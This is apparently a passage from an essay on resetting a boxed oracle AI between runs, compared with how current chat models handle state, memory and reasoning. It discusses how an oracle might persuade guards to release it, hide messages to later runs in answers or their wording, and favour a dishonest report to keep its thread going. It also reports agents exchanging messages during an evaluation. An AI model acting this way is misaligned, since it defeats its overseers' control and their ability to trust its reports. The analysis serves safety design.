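Current models' successes in these experiments are better evidence about a superintelligence than their failures. If Claude Opus 4.7 can recognise a journalist from 150 words, a far more capable oracle presumably could too. But the failure of some models to recognise the teenager's writing is weak evidence about what a better model would do. Scores on Lee's matching task ranged from 23% to 94% even among systems available in the same month.

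The small effect of personalisation is also hard to interpret. Current models may make poor use of personal information, or tailoring an argument to someone may do little to change their political views, however well the persuader does it. Only the second explanation would be reassuring about a superintelligence, and the experiments cannot distinguish between them.

In the 2025 study, models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive on average, which suggests gradual progress. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention theories that persuasion has hard psychological limits. But a trend among existing models cannot show whether a much more capable one would reach such a limit or find a method nobody has tried.

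Average shifts in opinion are also a poor guide to the chance of an escape. A message that moves political attitudes by 7 points does not have a 7% chance of persuading a guard to open the box, and guards who know the rule might be much harder to persuade than people with a mild opinion about taxes. But if an oracle had only a 2% chance of persuading each of 20 guards, and their decisions were independent, it would have about a one-in-three chance of persuading at least one. Resetting the oracle between guards would stop it from learning from each refusal, but every guard would still face the most persuasive message it could write without that experience.

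## What later runs still receive, and what resetting costs

When one question builds on another in Ord's procedure, people add the earlier answer to the oracle's database before they start the next run, according to *Thinking inside the box*. The earlier questions and answers supplied this way make up an answer record. The record lets an oracle help with work that takes many steps, but it also means that earlier runs determine part of what later runs receive.

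Suppose a port authority asks whether it should move its ferry terminal to the north shore, and the oracle answers yes. To reach that answer, the oracle may have modelled the tides, compared six other sites and found that the north shore was only slightly better than the old shipyard. The reset erases this work. The next run, which is asked whether the terminal needs a second berth, receives only the conclusion that the terminal should move to the north shore.

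Losing the working is good for safety because any private plan the oracle made during the run is lost too. But it also loses information the engineers would have liked to keep for the next run, such as how confident the oracle was in each answer. A "yes" that the oracle thought 55% likely to be right looks the same in the record as one it thought 99% likely. If 20 answers each have a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is only about 36%, and an oracle relying on them in a later run cannot tell which ones to doubt.

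Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no would leave more room for a hidden message, but Armstrong notes in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* that people may then need fewer follow-up questions. A probability to three significant figures can carry nearly 10 bits and a yes or no only one, so the probability would have to replace about ten yes-or-no questions to avoid increasing that room overall.

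### Working that a later run can repeat

A restored oracle may also be able to recover its erased reasoning. It starts from the same state as before, so if the record includes the question about the north shore, it can think that question through again. If it uses no randomness and has the same facts, it could repeat the same steps and reach the same comparison of sites, along with any private plan it made the first time. Leaving the answers out of the record would not prevent this, because the oracle could work from the earlier questions alone.

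Repeating an earlier run's calculations takes time, so a strict time limit would help prevent it. Randomness in the calculations would also make exact repetition less likely, although a plan that seemed obviously good in one run would probably seem good in the next.

A full record could bring back the oracle's motive to survive. In the earlier cancer research example, a reset made the honest report the better choice because neither report could keep the faulty oracle's thread going.

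Suppose that the oracle regards a later run that reads its record as partly a continuation of its own thread, to an extent *c* between 0 and 1. With the figures from that example, the honest report is worth 0.95 + 0.4*c* and the encouraging one 0.60 + 1.8*c*, so the encouraging report is worth more whenever *c* is above 0.25. A single "yes" in a database would hardly raise *c* that high, but a full transcript that included the oracle's reasoning might. If the oracle learned its goals in training, its builders would not know what value of *c* it gave to each kind of record.

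### A project in 20 questions

The port authority could split its project into 20 yes-or-no questions. If each run receives only its own question, run 20 has no information about the first 19 runs and cannot build on their answers. The engineers could write "the terminal will stand on the north shore" into question 20, but they would then be passing on an earlier answer inside the question.

If run 20 receives the first 19 answers, it receives up to 19 bits chosen by earlier runs, which can form 524,288 patterns. An honest oracle would not use its answers to send messages to later runs, because the facts would settle what it said. A dishonest one could do so safely only where nobody would notice a wrong answer. If the engineers can check 14 of the 19 answers, the earlier runs can freely choose only the other five, which leaves 32 patterns. Häggström found it unclear whether an unfriendly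 oracle could do harm in practice through single bits like these.

Longer answers carry much more information. Suppose each answer is a paragraph that the oracle could have worded in a thousand equally good ways. The choice of wording carries nearly 10 bits, or about 190 bits over 19 paragraphs, not counting the paragraphs' content. People can remove most of the information in the wording by restating each answer in their own words before they add it to the record.

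| What people give run 20 | Bits that earlier runs could have chosen | What run 20 can build on |
|---|---|---|
| A question that people wrote before the project began | 0 | Nothing from earlier runs |
| The question and the two answers it depends on | 2 | The two decisions that matter most to it |
| The question and all 19 yes-or-no answers | 19 | Every decision so far |
| The question and 19 full paragraphs | About 190 from wording alone | Every decision and the reasons given |

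Each earlier answer that people give the oracle makes it more useful but makes the reset less complete. The option in the second row is often a good compromise, since few questions in a real project depend on all the earlier answers. But someone has to judge which answers matter, and may leave out one that turns out to be important.

### The people who ask the questions

Resetting the oracle does not erase people's memories, so its earlier answers still affect what they ask next, even if they never show those answers to a later run. If the oracle had rejected the north shore, the port authority would have asked about the shipyard next. The run that received that question might guess that another site had been rejected. More importantly, the first run's answer would have determined what the second run worked on. Over 20 questions, the answers could steer the engineers along any of more than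 a million paths.

The engineers could break this link by writing every question in advance and asking all of them, whatever the answers. This is easy when the questions are independent, but in the ferry project each answer leads to a different next question. If each question has two possible answers, a chain of three questions would require asking seven (one at the first step, two at the second and four at the third), where people would normally ask only three, and a chain of 20 would require asking 1,048,575.

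The engineers could compromise by dividing the chain into four groups of five. Each group would contain 31 possible questions, and they would ask all 31 before looking at any answers. The project would take 124 runs instead of 20, but the answers would influence the choice of questions only three times, between groups. This might be reasonable if a run took a minute, but probably not if it took a day.

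The read-only module of background facts can also link the runs. If the port authority starts building on the north shore and the operators then update the module with recent news, the next run can read about the construction. If the operators don't update the module, the oracle's facts go out of date. They can't keep the oracle fully informed about the port while hiding the effects of its earlier answers there.

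### Slower work, repeated mistakes and competition

Resetting makes the oracle repeat work. Suppose it needs ten hours to model the harbour's currents and another hour to answer each question. An oracle with a memory could build the model once and answer all 20 questions in 30 hours. An oracle that loses the model at every reset would need 220 hours. The record of yes-or-no answers doesn't help, because it contains none of the model.

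The oracle could output the whole model as an answer for people to add to the database, but that would be an enormous message for a later run to receive. The engineers would be safer building the model with ordinary software and putting it in the read-only module, if they know how.

Resetting also stops the oracle from learning from corrections. Suppose it says that the terminal needs no wave barrier, but tests in a water tank show that one is needed. The engineers can correct the record for the rest of the project. But when another port asks a similar question, the restored oracle will probably make the same mistake, because its saved state has not changed. The engineers can add the lesson to the read-only module, but they have to work out what the lesson is and how widely it applies.

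Resetting the oracle after every answer lets people decide which lessons it keeps and stops it from learning which of its mistakes they tend to catch. If the builders instead retrained it on people's corrections, they would have to test the new saved state.

These drawbacks are hardest to accept when a competitor avoids them. A rival firm that lets its oracle remember could finish the ferry project in 30 hours and improve with each customer. Customers would notice the speed, but they could not tell whether either oracle had a motive that a reset would remove. The firm that resets would be giving up speed and improvement for a benefit that it could not easily demonstrate, and that might not exist if its oracle was harmless anyway.

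### Language models that start afresh

An oracle that resets can be compared with today's language models, which programmers usually reach through an API (application programming interface). The API lets a program send text to a model and receive its reply. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the Claude API is stateless by default, so a program has to send the full conversation with every request. OpenAI's developer documentation likewise describes each text request as "independent and stateless".

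A conversation through such an interface closely resembles Ord's procedure. The trained model is the saved state, each request is a run, and the earlier text is the answer record. If someone asks the model for a joke and then asks why it is funny, the second request has to include the joke. This setup is also close to using frequent fresh copies, as *An AI-in-a-box success model* recommends.

Programmers who send requests to Anthropic's models can write the model's earlier replies themselves, so they can shorten or restate an answer before the model reads it again. Operators of an oracle would need the same control to limit what passes between runs.

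Repeating the text to a language model can be cheap, even though the amount adds up. If a conversation has 20 exchanges of 500 tokens each (tokens are words or pieces of words), the program sends 95,000 tokens of earlier text in total, ten times as many as if it sent each earlier exchange once. Services can reduce the cost by storing their processing of text they have already received. On 7 October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* announced that reading such stored text with Claude Sonnet 5.5 would cost a twentieth of the normal input price. This lowers the cost of rereading the record, but not of repeating any reasoning the record leaves out.

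#### Reasoning that passes to the next request

Many current models reason before they answer, and developers increasingly let them keep that reasoning. When a program manages the conversation itself, OpenAI returns the reasoning in encrypted form by default, and some models can use it again if the program sends it back. On some platforms, a conversation that moves to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, even keeps the reasoning that several other Claude models produced.

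Returning the model's encrypted reasoning to it is a significant departure from Ord's procedure, because the reset was supposed to erase that private reasoning. The model can also use the encrypted text, while the programmer who returns it cannot read it. Restating the oracle's answers would do little good if people attached its original reasoning in a form they could not check.

Correcting an earlier answer can also require discarding the reasoning that followed it. Claude Fable 5.2 rejects a request if a programmer edits an earlier message and then sends back the reasoning from a later turn.

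#### Stored conversations and memory

Developers can also let the company store the record. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days unless the developer turns this off, but its conversation objects are exempt from that limit and last longer. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic launched a test version of message threads, which keep a conversation on its servers so a program only has to send new messages. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. These features mainly change who holds the record, because the model still works from the earlier conversation.

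Memory in consumer apps is a bigger change because it carries information from one conversation to another. OpenAI began testing it in ChatGPT in February 2024 so that people would not have to repeat themselves (*Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, 2024). OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how the feature developed, and Anthropic's *Release notes* give the dates for Claude's memory.

| Date | Service | Change |
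|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | ChatGPT | Saved memories launch, mostly recording what users ask it to remember |
| 10 April 2025 | ChatGPT | It starts to draw on all past conversations, initially for paying users |
| 23 October 2025 | Claude | Memory reaches subscribers to the Max plan, with Pro following |
| 2 March 2026 | Claude | Memory becomes available to everyone, including free users |
| June 2026 | ChatGPT | A new system for combining information from many chats begins to roll out |
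| 10 July 2026 | Claude | It starts to update separate memory entries during conversations |
| 25 August 2026 | Claude | Chat and Cowork, its tool for longer tasks, start to share a memory |

After the April 2025 change, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) observed that ChatGPT could behave as if it recalled earlier conversations. The surrounding software was supplying information from old chats, much as Ord's operators would add old answers to a database. The trained model itself had not acquired a memory in the human sense.

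The important difference is that in Ord's procedure, people decide whether later runs will see an answer. ChatGPT now builds its memories in a background process, and Claude updates its own entries while it talks to the user. If an oracle worked like this, an earlier run could choose both its answer and what to pass on to later runs.

Users keep some control over what these apps remember. Anthropic lists everything Claude remembers in its settings, where users can edit or delete any item. OpenAI lets users turn memory off or open a temporary chat that neither uses nor updates it. But deleting an ordinary chat does not delete the memories that came from it. Users of these apps now have to choose a clean start rather than getting one by default.

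Training can also carry information from earlier answers into later runs, though more slowly. OpenAI may use ChatGPT conversations to improve its models unless users opt out, but it excludes business customers' conversations by default. A reset returns a model to its saved state, but if its developers train the next version on old conversations, that version's saved state will include traces of earlier answers, and resets will restore them.

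These companies' move towards memory shows how attractive it is to people who sell AI. It does not show that they abandoned a precaution against a scheming oracle, because none of them presents a stateless interface as one. To advertise its new system, OpenAI compared two answers to a question about flash equipment for underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT gave a general shopping list. With memory, it recommended a product that fitted the user's camera. OpenAI chose the example to promote its product, but a company that reset its oracle after every answer would have to explain to customers why they kept getting general answers.

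### Runs with other ways to affect the world

All of this assumes that each run affects the world only through its answer. If a run can also save a file elsewhere or send an email, resetting the oracle does not undo that action, and a later run may come across the result. The operators would then have no complete list of what had passed between runs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages during an OpenAI evaluation. This is evidence that the assumption can fail for systems with tools.

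Some products have no clear point at which a run ends. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, each with its own cloud computer. Resetting a dot after an answer would require stopping its other work and wiping both its memory and its computer. Any changes it had already made in the user's connected apps would still be there when it started again.
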